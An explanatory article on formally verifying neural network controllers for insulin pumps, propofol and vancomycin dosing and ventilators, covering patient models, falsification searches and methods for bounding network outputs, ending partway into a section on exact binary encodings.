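# Formal verification of neural network controllers for drug dosing and mechanical ventilation

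## How automated dosing and ventilation work, and where neural networks enter

Formally verifying a neural network controller means proving mathematically that, in a model of the system it controls, it can never cause a state that someone has defined as unacceptable. In medicine, such controllers set the rate of an insulin pump, the infusion rate of an anaesthetic or the pressure of a ventilator. The unacceptable state might be a blood glucose below 70 mg/dL or an airway pressure high enough to injure a lung.

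Automatic control of the body long predates neural network controllers. Engineers did the pioneering work more than half a century ago, according to *Physiological Closed-Loop Control (PCLC) Systems* (Khodaei, Candelino and colleagues, 2019), and the basic arrangement has not changed. A sensor measures something about the patient. A controller, an algorithm, turns the measurement into a command, and an actuator such as a pump or a valve carries it out. The patient's body responds, and the sensor measures the response. Because each action affects the next measurement, engineers call this a closed loop. A clinician still chooses the target and supervises the therapy. A nurse who reads a monitor and adjusts a drip also closes a loop, according to *A comparison of propofol-to-BIS post-operative intensive care sedation*, but by hand and at irregular intervals.

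Two conventional algorithms are common. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller computes its command from the current distance to the target, the accumulated error, and how fast the measurement is changing. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a patient model, a set of equations for how the body responds. At each reading, it searches for the sequence of future doses with the best predicted outcome, delivers only the first dose, and repeats the search at the next reading.

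### Insulin

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated insulin delivery system, or artificial pancreas, supplies it from a pump through a thin tube under the skin. A continuous glucose monitor (CGM), also under the skin, sends a reading every few minutes, and the controller uses it to compute a dose. The usual target band is 70 to 180 mg/dL, and the standard score is time in range, the share of the day spent inside that band. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which harms the kidneys, eyes and nerves over years and can lead sooner to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. *Towards a Verified Artificial Pancreas*, by Cameron, Fainekos and colleagues, describes how too much insulin can cause seizures, coma or death.

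The first system on the market, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G of 2017, used a PID algorithm, according to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*. Cameron and colleagues write out a controller of this family, which every five minutes computes

$$r = K_p(G - G_0) + K_i I_e + K_d D - \gamma\,\mathrm{IOB}.$$

Here $G$ is the glucose reading, $G_0$ is the target of 100 mg/dL, $I_e$ is the accumulated error, $D$ is the rate of change, and the constants $K_p$, $K_i$, $K_d$ and $\gamma$ weight the terms. IOB, or insulin on board, is the insulin from earlier doses that is still active. The pump delivers $r$ up to a fixed maximum, and delivers nothing when $r$ is negative because it cannot remove insulin from the body.

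Stopping insulin delivery takes a long time to have any effect. In the patient model that the University of Virginia uses for its controller, insulin passes through two compartments under the skin, then the blood plasma, then a "remote" compartment, where it begins to lower glucose. *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that insulin's action peaks about 60 minutes after the dose. A controller that decides every five minutes therefore makes about a dozen more decisions before the first dose peaks, and that dose keeps acting for hours. Some experimental pumps also carry glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, but insulin alone remains the established therapy.

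After a meal, carbohydrate can raise glucose faster than insulin delivered under the skin can lower it, and the controller gets no advance signal unless the user announces the meal. In early feasibility studies of fully automatic systems, glucose climbed after meals. Developers then moved to a hybrid design in which the user announces each meal beforehand, as *Utility and precision evidence of technology* recounts. Fully closed loops without announcements have since returned, including CamAPS HX, an MPC system whose use *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* describes. Exercise and failing sensors or tubing also disturb the loop, and the CGM reading is a delayed and noisy estimate of blood glucose.

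### Propofol

For general anaesthesia, the actuator is a syringe pump that delivers propofol, a drug that acts within minutes. The sensor is usually a processed brain-wave signal, most often the bispectral index (BIS), a number from 0 to 100 on which lower means more deeply unconscious. The usual range for surgery is 40 to 60. In the randomised trial *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, a closed loop kept patients in that range for 84% of the maintenance phase, compared with 80% when clinicians adjusted the propofol.

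As with insulin, the infusion rate of propofol can't go below zero. If a surgeon's incision rouses the patient and raises the index, the controller can give more drug, but if the patient sinks too deep, it can only stop the infusion and wait. *Online and personalised control of the Depth of hypnosis during induction*, a simulation study, found that its controllers handled awakenings more easily than dangerous depth. It reported adequate control in 16 of 17 patient models. In the seventeenth, the delay between infusion and response was 145 seconds, nearly 100 seconds longer than average. The study had already excluded three of its original 20 patient models because their controllers responded too slowly, so control was adequate in 16 of 20 overall, and the failures were in the patients least like the average.

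### The ventilator

A mechanical ventilator pushes gas into the lungs and lets it out. Its main settings are the tidal volume (the size of a breath), the respiratory rate, the fraction of oxygen in the gas, and the positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP), the pressure left in the airway between breaths to keep the lungs from collapsing. A fast control loop moves valves many times within a breath so that pressure or flow follows the intended curve, while a slower loop changes the settings as the patient's condition changes. Researchers have tried neural networks in the fast loop too.

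INTELLiVENT-ASV, a commercial mode on Hamilton Medical ventilators, automates the slow loop. According to *Effect of automated versus conventional ventilation on mechanical power of ventilation*, it measures airway pressure, blood oxygen (with a fingertip sensor) and exhaled carbon dioxide, and uses separate controllers for PEEP, delivered oxygen and the volume of gas moved per minute. Clinicians choose the target ranges. One trial protocol, *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, limits PEEP to 5–12 cm H₂O and delivered oxygen to 30–100%.

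Gas leaves the lung in seconds, so a ventilator can correct an error far sooner than a drug pump can, but it can also cause harm in a single breath. Lung stiffness and airway resistance vary between patients and change with illness, and a patient may cough or try to inhale while the machine is pushing air in. The sensors are indirect here too, so under the protocol clinicians shift the carbon dioxide target when the exhaled and blood values differ by 5 mm Hg or more.

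### Three places for a network

A feed-forward neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers $y$, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $A$, adds a list of offsets $b$, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry. The most common is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a layer computes $\max(0, Ay + b)$. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples, and then the weights stay fixed. A ReLU network is piecewise affine, meaning that its input space divides into many flat-sided regions, and inside each region the network is a linear formula plus a constant.

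The design closest to conventional practice replaces the patient model inside an MPC controller with a neural network. The network forecasts glucose for each candidate sequence of doses, and an optimiser still chooses among them. Zhang and colleagues build such a system around a Transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Their Transformer encodes up to a day of glucose readings and doses. A forecast error can affect the patient only through the dose the optimiser chooses, subject to any dose limits. But a dose within those limits can still lead to a dangerous glucose level an hour later.

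A network can also replace the whole MPC computation. MPC chooses doses $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ to minimise

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} L(x_k, u_k) + M(x_N), \qquad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the patient's state at step $k$, $f$ is the patient model, and $L$ and $M$ are penalties for undesirable states and doses. However long the search takes, its result depends only on the starting state, so the procedure amounts to a function $u = \mathrm{MPC}(x)$, and a network can learn a function from examples. ReLU networks suit the job. When the model is linear and the penalties quadratic, theory shows that $\mathrm{MPC}(x)$ is itself piecewise affine, with so many regions that a small chip often cannot store them as a table.

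Castillo, Pryor and colleagues did this for the University of Virginia's insulin controller in *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control* (2025). Their network has 24 ReLU layers of 16 units each. It takes up 41 kB and needs about 1 kB of working memory, while a standard solver for the original problem needs at least 110 kB. The original also took 180 times as long to compute. Two such networks received an investigational device exemption from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which permits tests of an unapproved device in people, and have since dosed volunteers in small trials. The original controller penalises a predicted glucose below 70 mg/dL but does not forbid it, so proving that a network copies it perfectly would not prove that glucose stays above 70.

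The imitation is never perfect, and in a closed loop a slightly wrong dose moves the patient to a state slightly outside the training examples, where the next dose is worse. Chen, Paoletti and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *MPC-guided Imitation Learning of Neural Network Policies for the Artificial Pancreas* by changing how they gathered examples. In each round of training, they steered a virtual patient with an MPC controller that was also penalized for departing from the network's current choice, and they raised the penalty as the network improved. This took the patient into the states that the network's own dosing would produce. The ordinary MPC, with access to the patient's true state, then supplied the correct dose for each of them. After 20 rounds, the network kept virtual patients in range 79.6% of the time, compared with 17.35% for a network trained for as long on the MPC's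 own trajectories.

The network is recurrent, meaning it keeps a memory of past inputs, and it computes doses directly from CGM readings without a separate step to estimate the patient's state. On a varied virtual cohort it achieved 85.6% time in range, against 77.2% for MPC working from estimated states and 99.2% for MPC given the true state, which no real device has. All the controllers also received the true size and timing of upcoming meals. This removes the hardest disturbance, so the figures probably overstate how well every controller would perform in practice.

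The remaining option is reinforcement learning, which trains the network to choose doses by reward instead of imitation. Training usually uses a simulator or recorded data and gradually shifts the policy towards the doses that score best. A typical reward, in the form Zhang and colleagues give, adds points for each time step with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL and subtracts points for steps below 70 or above 250 and for insulin used. Because these points are summed, enough good hours can offset a bad one. Developers cannot let such a policy experiment freely on patients, and if it is trained on records, its choices are guesses wherever its doses differ from the recorded ones. There is also no reference controller to compare its doses with, as there always is for a network trained by imitation.

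### Why good averages leave a gap

Zhang and colleagues tested their controller on ten virtual patients. On average, the patients spent 77.6% of the time in the target glucose range and 3.8% below 70 mg/dL. The worst-off patients spent 11.0% of the time below 70 mg/dL, which rose to 37.4% when 5% of the continuous glucose monitor readings were missing at random.

The same thing happens in the training data of a network that imitates a controller. Castillo and colleagues simulated 4.5 million days and collected about 1.3 billion pairs of state and dose, most of them near-duplicates from ordinary hours. A network trained on all of these pairs does well in common states and worse in rare ones, so they kept a state only if it lay far enough from every state already kept. They then compared the MPC dose at each simulated state with the dose at the nearest kept state. Tightening the spacing tenfold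 cut the average difference from 7.4 to 1.8, but the largest fell only from 303 to 299. Including the difference in dose in the distance measure cut the largest to 6.5, because it keeps more examples from regions where a small change in state changes the dose sharply. The data still have gaps, since at the finest spacing about a quarter of the states from the last simulations were far enough from every kept state to count as new.

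*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review, reports that 99% of the doses from a later and smaller Virginia network fell within 0.0317 units of the original controller's, with no deviations when glucose was below 70. That is a close match, but at one dose every five minutes, the remaining 1% comes to about three doses a day, and the percentage doesn't limit how far off those doses can be.

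More simulation helps only to a point, because unusual situations arise from combinations of factors. Cameron and colleagues describe a single night with a PID controller by nearly 130 numbers: the size and timing of dinner and a snack, the insulin the patient takes for them, and a sensor error at each reading. Testing every combination of just two values for each number would take around $10^{39}$ simulated nights. Clinical trials cover even fewer situations than simulation. If nobody has severe low blood sugar in 1,000 patient-days, the usual 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3 in 1,000 days, or roughly one episode per user per year.

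One answer is to search deliberately for violations instead of running a fixed set of scenarios. Cameron and colleagues used an optimiser to vary the 130 numbers and push the simulated patient as close as possible to a violation. Within five seconds it found a night on which glucose reached 472 mg/dL, above their limit of 350. It then searched for nearly an hour for a night on which glucose fell below 70, but the lowest it found was about 75. There may be no such night within the stated ranges, or the search may have missed it, and searching longer without finding one would not settle the question. A proof could, because it covers every combination of values in those ranges.

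## What a safety guarantee says, and the patient model inside it

A safety guarantee for a closed loop is one statement with several "for every" clauses. Write $x(t)$ for the state of the loop at time $t$: the patient's glucose or drug level, the insulin or drug elsewhere in the body, and whatever the controller remembers. The general form is

$$\forall x_0\in\mathcal X_0,\ \forall p\in\mathcal P,\ \forall d\in\mathcal D,\ \forall e\in\mathcal E,\ \forall t\in[0,T]:\quad x(t;\,x_0,p,d,e)\in\mathcal S,$$

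where $\forall$ means "for every". Here $x_0$ is the starting state, $p$ is the list of numbers that make one patient differ from another (insulin sensitivity, for instance), $d$ is the disturbance over time, such as meals, and $e$ is the sensor's error at each reading. $T$ is the horizon and $\mathcal S$ is the set of acceptable states. The controller has no symbol because its designer fixes it before the proof begins. It is part of $x(t;x_0,p,d,e)$, together with a patient model that turns each dose into the next state.

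Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, in *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model*, fill in every part of this formula for a simple conventional controller that switches between five preset pump rates according to the sensor reading. They offer it as a benchmark, not for clinical use. The patient starts the night with glucose anywhere from 120 to 160 mg/dL and a meal of 50 to 90 grams of carbohydrate. The sensor may be wrong by up to 10 mg/dL in either direction at each of 144 readings, five minutes apart, so the horizon is 720 minutes. Glucose must never fall below 70 mg/dL, never rise above 300, and lie between 70 and 180 during the last two hours. For one choice of pump rates, they proved the first two requirements, but the third failed.

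The formula contains no probabilities, so the proof has to hold even if the sensor reads 10 mg/dL too high at every step while glucose is falling, although real sensor errors rarely follow that pattern. The time clause covers the minutes between readings but nothing after minute 720.

The patient clause is much weaker in this example because the proof uses one published set of parameters, so $\mathcal P$ contains a single person. An earlier study of a PID controller for use during surgery had the opposite gap. According to Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, it proved safety over ranges of patient parameters but left out meals and sensor noise. Each proof covers every case in its own set.

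### Proof, testing and falsification

Testing runs the loop on chosen or random cases and counts the failures. For example, *SENTIL* (2026) simulates 1,000 days of insulin pump use, with three meals a day, in 4.3 minutes and estimates the probability that the pump meets its requirement. The estimate depends on how the simulator samples patients and meals.

Falsification is a deliberate search for a failure, like the one Cameron and colleagues ran on a simulated PID controller. In *Model-Based Falsification of an Artificial Pancreas Control System*, Sankaranarayanan, Kumar and colleagues ran such a search on the real software of an overnight insulin controller. The software is about 900 lines of MATLAB, and an earlier version had already been through clinical trials. It forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead, normally stops the pump if the forecast is 80 mg/dL or lower, and may add insulin if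 it is 150 or higher. The search could vary 127 inputs: 120 sensor errors of up to 20 mg/dL each, plus the meals and the patient's own insulin settings. Each simulated night received a robustness score, which measures how far the night was from violating the requirement and is negative if the requirement was violated.

The search found violations of eight of ten requirements. On one night the pump resumed delivery while glucose was below 70 because sensor errors had made the forecast wrong. On another it shut off for five minutes while glucose was near 400. An engineer can replay such a night to look for the cause, and the study proposes repairs, such as requiring the sensor reading to exceed a minimum before delivery resumes.

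The search found no violations of the other two requirements. One is that the controller must not command extra insulin when glucose is at or below 80. In about 750 simulations over seven and a half hours, the closest case was a five-minute burst of extra insulin at a glucose of about 90. The other is that the controller must not let glucose pass 300 on a night when the same patient would have stayed under 180 without it. The search tested this with about 700 simulations over ten hours. As with the earlier PID search, finding no violations does not prove that the controller meets either requirement.

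A proof attempt can fail even when the controller is safe. With their first choice of pump rates, Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan computed a set of reachable glucose values that extended past 300, but none of their simulations went that high. Their tool over-approximates the reachable set, so the loop may never reach values above 300. A successful proof does establish safety, but only for the model. Falsification could run the clinical software unchanged, whereas the proof needed a far simpler controller and simplified patient equations.

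### The Bergman glucose model

Some requirements can be checked without a patient model. Kumar (2016), in *Formal verification of Artificial Pancreas*, fed the same overnight controller arbitrary smooth glucose curves in place of a patient. This is enough to check whether the pump stops when the reading is low. The curves don't respond to insulin, so this test can't show where glucose goes next. Verifying that, or any other claim about the patient, requires equations for the patient.

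The Bergman minimal model has only three. In the form that Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, use, they are

$$\dot G=-S_G\,G-X(G+G_b)+m,\qquad \dot X=-P_2X+P_3I,\qquad \dot I=-n(I+I_b)+\frac{u}{V}.$$

A dot means the rate of change per minute. $G$ is glucose relative to the patient's resting level $G_b$, and $I$ is plasma insulin relative to its resting level $I_b$. $X$ is the "remote" insulin action, the delayed effect through which insulin lowers glucose. The meal adds glucose at rate $m$, and the pump adds insulin at rate $u$.

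| Parameter | Meaning | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| $S_G$ | how fast glucose returns to its resting level without extra insulin | 0.028 per minute |
| $P_2$ | how fast the remote action fades | 0.025 per minute |
| $P_3$ | how strongly plasma insulin builds up the remote action | $1.3\times10^{-5}$ per mU/L per minute² |
| $n$ | how fast the body clears insulin from plasma | 5/54, about 0.093 per minute |
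| $V$ | volume through which the insulin spreads | 12 litres |

Suppose the pump runs 11 mU per minute (0.66 units an hour) above the patient's resting need. Plasma insulin settles about 10 mU/L above its resting level, and $X$ settles at about $10P_3/P_2=0.0052$ per minute. Setting $\dot G=0$ with no meal gives $G=-XG_b/(S_G+X)$, so glucose settles at about 67 mg/dL for a patient who rests at 80 mg/dL. If $P_3$ is three times larger, the same pump rate lowers glucose to about 51 mg/dL, below the 54 mg/dL that Singh and colleagues treat as severe hypoglycemia.

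The model leaves out the slow absorption of insulin from under the skin, so $u$ goes straight into plasma, as it would from an intravenous drip. It also leaves out the sensor's lag. Singh and colleagues list both as future work.

### The one-compartment drug model

For drugs other than insulin, the usual starting point is simpler still. The one-compartment model treats the body as a single well-mixed volume $V_d$. A dose $D$ waits to be absorbed, and it enters the blood at a rate proportional to the amount still waiting. The drug leaves at a rate proportional to its concentration $C$. If $A$ is the amount still waiting, then

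$$\dot A=-k_aA,\qquad \dot C=\frac{k_aA}{V_d}-k_eC,\qquad A(0)=D,$$

and solving these gives

$$C(t)=\frac{D\,k_a}{V_d(k_a-k_e)}\left(e^{-k_et}-e^{-k_at}\right).$$

The concentration rises, peaks at $t^*=\ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a-k_e)$, and decays. Doubling the dose doubles the whole curve, and the curves from successive doses add. This makes the model convenient for proofs, because the greatest harm a single dose can do depends only on its peak concentration, which is proportional to the dose.

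In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) use this model to verify a neural network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that damages the kidneys when its concentration is too high and fails to treat the infection when it is too low. They note that more accurate models with several compartments exist, but chose this one to keep the proof manageable. They define a patient as someone aged 18 to 89 who weighs 50 to 100 kg, with temperature and white blood cell count in stated ranges and a starting concentration between zero and the safe limit. Whoever checks the network has to supply the constants $k_a$, $k_e$ and $V_d$, so each check covers one set of constants.

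The proof uses an equation for a swallowed dose, which is the wrong route for vancomycin in severe infections. Hospitals infuse the drug into a vein because the gut absorbs very little of it, and the concentration then peaks at about the end of the infusion. That peak can also be calculated, so the error doesn't invalidate the method.

### The Dalla Man model and the simulator built on it

The Dalla Man model describes glucose and insulin in much more detail. It has 10 variables and nearly 40 patient parameters, according to *A Data-Driven Approach to Artificial Pancreas Verification and Synthesis* by Kushner, Bortz and colleagues. Besides the compartments that the University of Virginia's controller also models, it tracks insulin in the liver. In the model, insulin both reduces how much glucose the liver produces and increases how much tissues take up. Glucose under the skin, where the sensor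 sits, lags plasma glucose by about ten minutes in the parameter set that Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan give. Three more variables track a meal through the stomach and gut, for 13 in all.

The UVA/Padova simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padova, combines this model with a population of virtual patients. Its 2008 version has 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children, whose parameters are drawn at random from a joint distribution (*A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*). Developers use it to test closed-loop controllers, new insulins and glucose sensors before human trials, and the FDA accepts it in place of animal studies for some of these. They also use it to test learned controllers. For example, *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* tests a controller that combines reinforcement learning with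 MPC on 10 virtual adults and 10 virtual children.

The simulator is itself a model, and its developers have had to correct it. The 2008 version underestimated hypoglycaemia, so the 2013 revision changed how insulin acts when glucose is low and added the body's own glucagon response. A proof of "never below 70" against the 2008 equations would have been correct, but only for simulated patients whose glucose fell less often, or less far, than real people's does. By contrast, the equations that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used have no glucagon response, so some of the lows in their simulations may be deeper than a real patient's would be.

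### Who is in the stated range

Whoever writes the proof chooses $\mathcal P$. Singh and colleagues require only that each Bergman parameter lie between two known positive bounds, which they say can come from clinical data and earlier studies. Their controller consists of a few explicit formulas, with no neural network. They prove that, under a list of conditions, it keeps glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL forever, for every patient within those bounds and every meal absorbed below a maximum rate.

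Widening the bounds makes those conditions harder to meet. For example, suppose a patient who rests at 80 mg/dL has drifted down to 70, so that $G=-10$, with the pump off and no meal. The first Bergman equation becomes $\dot G=10S_G-70X$, so glucose recovers only if $X$ is below $S_G/7$, or 0.004 per minute at the typical value of $S_G$. At steady state, about 8 mU/L of extra plasma insulin raises $X$ to that limit. If the range also includes patients whose $S_G$ is 30% lower, the limit falls to 0.0028. The controller must then be more cautious with insulin for every patient, including those who need a lot of it after a meal. If the range is wide enough, no controller settings work for the patients at both ends.

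The study's random simulations cover fairly narrow ranges. In 200 of the 300 runs, $S_G$, $P_2$ and $P_3$ varied by up to 30%, and in the other 100 only the meals varied. In a separate comparison, Singh and colleagues simulated a patient whose $P_3$ was three times the typical value, far outside that range. Glucose stayed between 70 and 180 in all of these runs, but they are tests, and the proof applies only within the bounds for which its conditions hold.

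Setting each parameter's range separately also allows combinations that may not exist in any person, such as the highest insulin sensitivity with the slowest insulin clearance. A proof that covers all of them errs on the side of caution but is harder to obtain. The simulator's joint distribution keeps the parameters in realistic combinations, but its 300 virtual patients are still a sample.

A harder problem is telling whether a given person's parameters lie in $\mathcal P$, even though the set is mathematically precise. Kushner and colleagues give two reasons why this is difficult with the Dalla Man model. Most of its variables can't be observed without highly intrusive measurements, and different sets of parameters can fit the same glucose and insulin records.

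A patient's physiology also changes during the day. In the general formula, $p$ takes one value for the whole run, so a guarantee of that form covers many patients with constant physiology but does not cover one patient whose insulin sensitivity differs between breakfast and midnight. Covering that patient requires a stronger clause that lets $p(t)$ vary within $\mathcal P$ over time. The argument of Singh and colleagues appears to hold under this clause, because each step uses only the bounds on the parameters at that instant, provided their assumed limits on the error in estimating $X$ and $I$ still hold. The simulator's 2008 and 2013 versions also left out daily variation, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at any hour, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, and the 2017 version added daily changes in sensitivity. *Towards the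 Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* used a commercial version without these changes and lists this as a limitation for simulations of several meals.

A richer model seems the obvious remedy, and Singh and colleagues show why it matters. They ran their controller without retuning on six virtual patients in the 13-variable simulator. Glucose never fell below 70, but with three meals a day all six patients went above 180, for between 1.25% and 10.42% of the time. Average time in range was 93.4%. That is good control by clinical standards, but it breaks the limit that the theorem guarantees for the three-variable model. They say that extending the proof to all 13 variables remains an open problem.

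The difficulty is partly computational, since a verification tool has to track a whole set of states at once, and each extra variable or uncertain parameter adds a dimension to that set. Even for a single parameter set, Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan had to replace the meal equations with a simpler fitted curve. They left the fitting error out of the proof, arguing that the original equations only approximate laboratory measurements anyway. This is reasonable, but it means their theorem is about the simplified equations.

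### Models fitted to one person's nights

In 2018 Kushner and colleagues took a different route and dropped the physiology. They had records from a home trial of an earlier device, with 50 people and 40 nights each. For each person they fitted equations that predict a range of future glucose values from past glucose and insulin on board:

$$G(t+\Delta_G)\in a_0G(t)+a_1G(t-\Delta_G)+b\,I(t-\Delta_I)+[L,U].$$

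Here $I$ is insulin on board, and $[L,U]$ is an interval wide enough to cover sensor noise, modelling error and anything else the equation leaves out. The fit constrains $a_0$ and $a_1$ to be positive and $b$ to be negative, because insulin lowers glucose. One patient's one-hour model has $a_0=0.62$, $a_1=0.58$, $b=-16.08$ and an interval from about −28 to +28. If that patient's glucose is 120 mg/dL now and was the same an hour ago, with one unit of insulin on board an hour ago, the model predicts between 100 and 156 mg/dL an hour from now.

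The study used several such models at once, each with a different look-ahead time, and kept only the glucose values that all of them allowed. This narrows the prediction but makes the true value more likely to fall outside it. If each of five models is right 99% of the time, all five are right together at least 95% of the time. The 99% figure rests on the observation that the errors cluster tightly. The general inequality that the study cites guarantees only 15/16 for each model, and five models at that level would guarantee only about 69%. On nights held back from the fitting, about 5% of readings fell outside the predicted range, so "every" in this guarantee means only every run that the fitted intervals allow.

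The controller was a published version of the PID algorithm behind the MiniMed 670G. Kushner and colleagues expressed the whole loop as an optimisation problem covering five hours in five-minute steps, and used a solver to find the highest and lowest glucose that any permitted run could reach. Before the start, glucose could be anywhere from 70 to 180 and insulin on board from 0.5 to 4 units.

The pump's delivery $u$ must equal the computed rate $r$ when $r$ is between 0 and the pump's maximum $i_{\max}$, and otherwise stay at the nearer limit. The study encodes this with a binary variable $w$ and four inequalities: $u\ge r$, $u\ge0$, $u\le r+i_{\max}w$ and $u\le i_{\max}(1-w)$. As printed, these have no solution when $r$ exceeds $i_{\max}$ or falls below $-i_{\max}$. A solver using them would discard such runs instead of holding the pump at its limit, so the computed glucose range could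 be too narrow. If the software used the inequalities as printed, the analysis was not strictly sound.

Doctors set this controller's main gain $K_p$ by a rule of thumb, the patient's daily insulin divided by 135. Under that rule, the analysis ruled out high glucose for 38 of 44 patients, but low glucose for only 2. Kushner and colleagues then tried seven larger or similar gains for each patient and fitted a new rule to the best ones. The new rule uses daily insulin and HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over several months. The best gains were between 1.24 and 4.9 times the old ones. A larger gain can help prevent low glucose because it also makes the pump cut back harder as glucose falls.

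In the study's results, the computed glucose bounds of 82% of patients stay within the limits for five hours of a night without meals under the new rule, compared with 5% under the old rule. The abstract also gives 82%, which matches 36 of 44, but the introduction gives 83% as the share of patients predicted to have significantly better control. These are predictions from fitted models, and nobody in the study received insulin under the new gains. The 5% for the old rule also looks far too low, since clinical results with PID systems are much better. Kushner and colleagues suggest that real devices have extra safety features, such as a shut-off when low glucose is likely, that the published equations leave out.

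The choice of data weakens the guarantee most for low glucose, which the new gains are supposed to prevent. The records have no daytime hours, meals or exercise. Kushner and colleagues also had to leave out every night on which someone needed emergency carbohydrate for low glucose, because the records didn't say how much the person ate. The models therefore learned least from the nights on which glucose fell dangerously low.

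## Bounding what a neural network can output

The personal models that Kushner, Bortz and colleagues fitted in 2018 are linear formulas, so a solver can compute the highest and lowest glucose they allow. A neural network, whether it forecasts glucose or chooses the dose, is harder to analyze. A proof needs lower and upper bounds on the network's output that hold for every input in a stated set.

A network with two ReLU units is enough to show how the methods for finding such bounds differ. Let $x$ be a requested dose, anywhere from 0 to 3 units, and let the network compute

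$$\text{dose}=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

When $x$ is below 1, the second term is zero and the dose equals the request. When $x$ is above 1, the dose is $x-(x-1)=1$. The network's true output range is therefore 0 to 1 unit. If the specification is that the dose must never exceed 1.5 units, the network meets it, but some methods can't prove that it does.

### Intervals

Interval arithmetic computes a lower and an upper bound for each operation in turn. Here $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ lies between 0 and 3. Since $x-1$ lies between −1 and 2, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ lies between 0 and 2. The difference therefore lies between $0-2=-2$ and $3-0=3$. These bounds are sound, because the true range lies inside them, but they don't prove the 1.5-unit limit, and they include negative doses, which no pump can deliver. They are loose because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent, although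 both contain the same $x$. A difference of 3 would require $x$ to be 3 in the first term and at most 1 in the second.

The method takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, places it at the fast end of a trade-off between computing time and tightness, where the bounds are loose.

Cutting the input range into pieces tightens the bounds. On a piece of width $w$ above $x=1$, intervals give a dose between $1-w$ and $1+w$, so one piece from 0 to 1 and four half-unit pieces from 1 to 3 are enough to prove the limit. This takes little computation with one input, but the glucose predictors described below have 14 inputs, and cutting each range in half once would produce $2^{14}$, or 16,384, pieces.

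### Zonotopes and star sets

A zonotope keeps track of shared inputs. It writes every quantity in the network as a centre plus multiples of common error terms, each of which can be anything from −1 to 1. The request becomes $x=1.5+1.5e_1$. It is never negative, so the first ReLU leaves it unchanged. The input to the second unit, $x-1=0.5+1.5e_1$, can be negative or positive, and a zonotope can't follow the bend in the ReLU at zero. The usual remedy is to enclose the bend between two parallel lines and add a new error term $e_2$ for the position between them. In this case the second unit's output becomes $\tfrac23+e_1+\tfrac13e_2$, and

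$$\text{dose}=\tfrac56+\tfrac12e_1-\tfrac13e_2.$$

Most of $e_1$ has cancelled, and the range is 0 to about 1.67. This is much tighter than the interval result but still too loose to prove a limit of 1.5, because the lower of the two parallel lines runs below the true ReLU. At $x=3$ that line allows the second unit an output of $\tfrac43$ when the real output is 2, so the upper bound on the dose is $3-\tfrac43$.

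A star set has the same form as a zonotope, but linear inequalities can also restrict the allowed combinations of error terms. The set can therefore be split exactly where a unit's slope changes. In the example, one star covers requests from 0 to 1, where the dose is $x$, and another covers requests from 1 to 3, where the dose is 1. Together they give the exact dose range, 0 to 1. However, each unit whose input can change sign may double the number of stars.

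### Linear relaxation

Another way to handle the bend is to replace the ReLU with the smallest triangle that contains it. If the input $z$ to a unit lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive, the output $y$ satisfies

$$y\ge0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

For the second unit, $z=x-1$, $l=-1$ and $u=2$, so the top edge of the triangle is $y\le\tfrac23x$. The dose, $x-y$, is at least $x/3$, which is never negative, and at most the smaller of $x$ and 1, so the triangle gives the true range, 0 to 1.

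Using all three inequalities for every unit means solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, for each bound. The verifier $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, uses a faster calculation. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain the steps. The verifier keeps the top edge of the triangle but replaces the two lower edges with a single line $y\ge\alpha z$, whose slope $\alpha$ can be any number from 0 to 1. It then works backwards from the output. For an upper bound on the dose, the second ReLU has a minus sign in front of it, so the verifier substitutes its lower line:

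$$\text{dose}\le x-\alpha(x-1)=(1-\alpha)x+\alpha.$$

The range of $x$ matters only at this point. The right-hand side is largest at $x=3$, where it equals $3-2\alpha$. With $\alpha=0$ the bound is 3, no better than the interval bound, and with $\alpha=1$ it is exactly 1. The verifier searches for good slopes automatically, using the same kind of gradient method that trains networks.

One backward pass takes about as long as one gradient computation in training. However, the lines depend on $l$ and $u$ for every unit, and the tightest values come from running the same procedure once for each $l$ and each $u$. If the final bound is still too loose, the verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the input range and bounds each part separately. Splitting tightens the lines and leaves fewer units whose input can change sign. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once.

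### Exact encoding with binary variables

A solver can also represent the ReLU exactly. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, do this with four inequalities and a variable $a$ that can only be 0 or 1:

$$y\ge z,\qquad y\ge0,\qquad y\le z-l(1-a),\qquad y\le u\,a.$$

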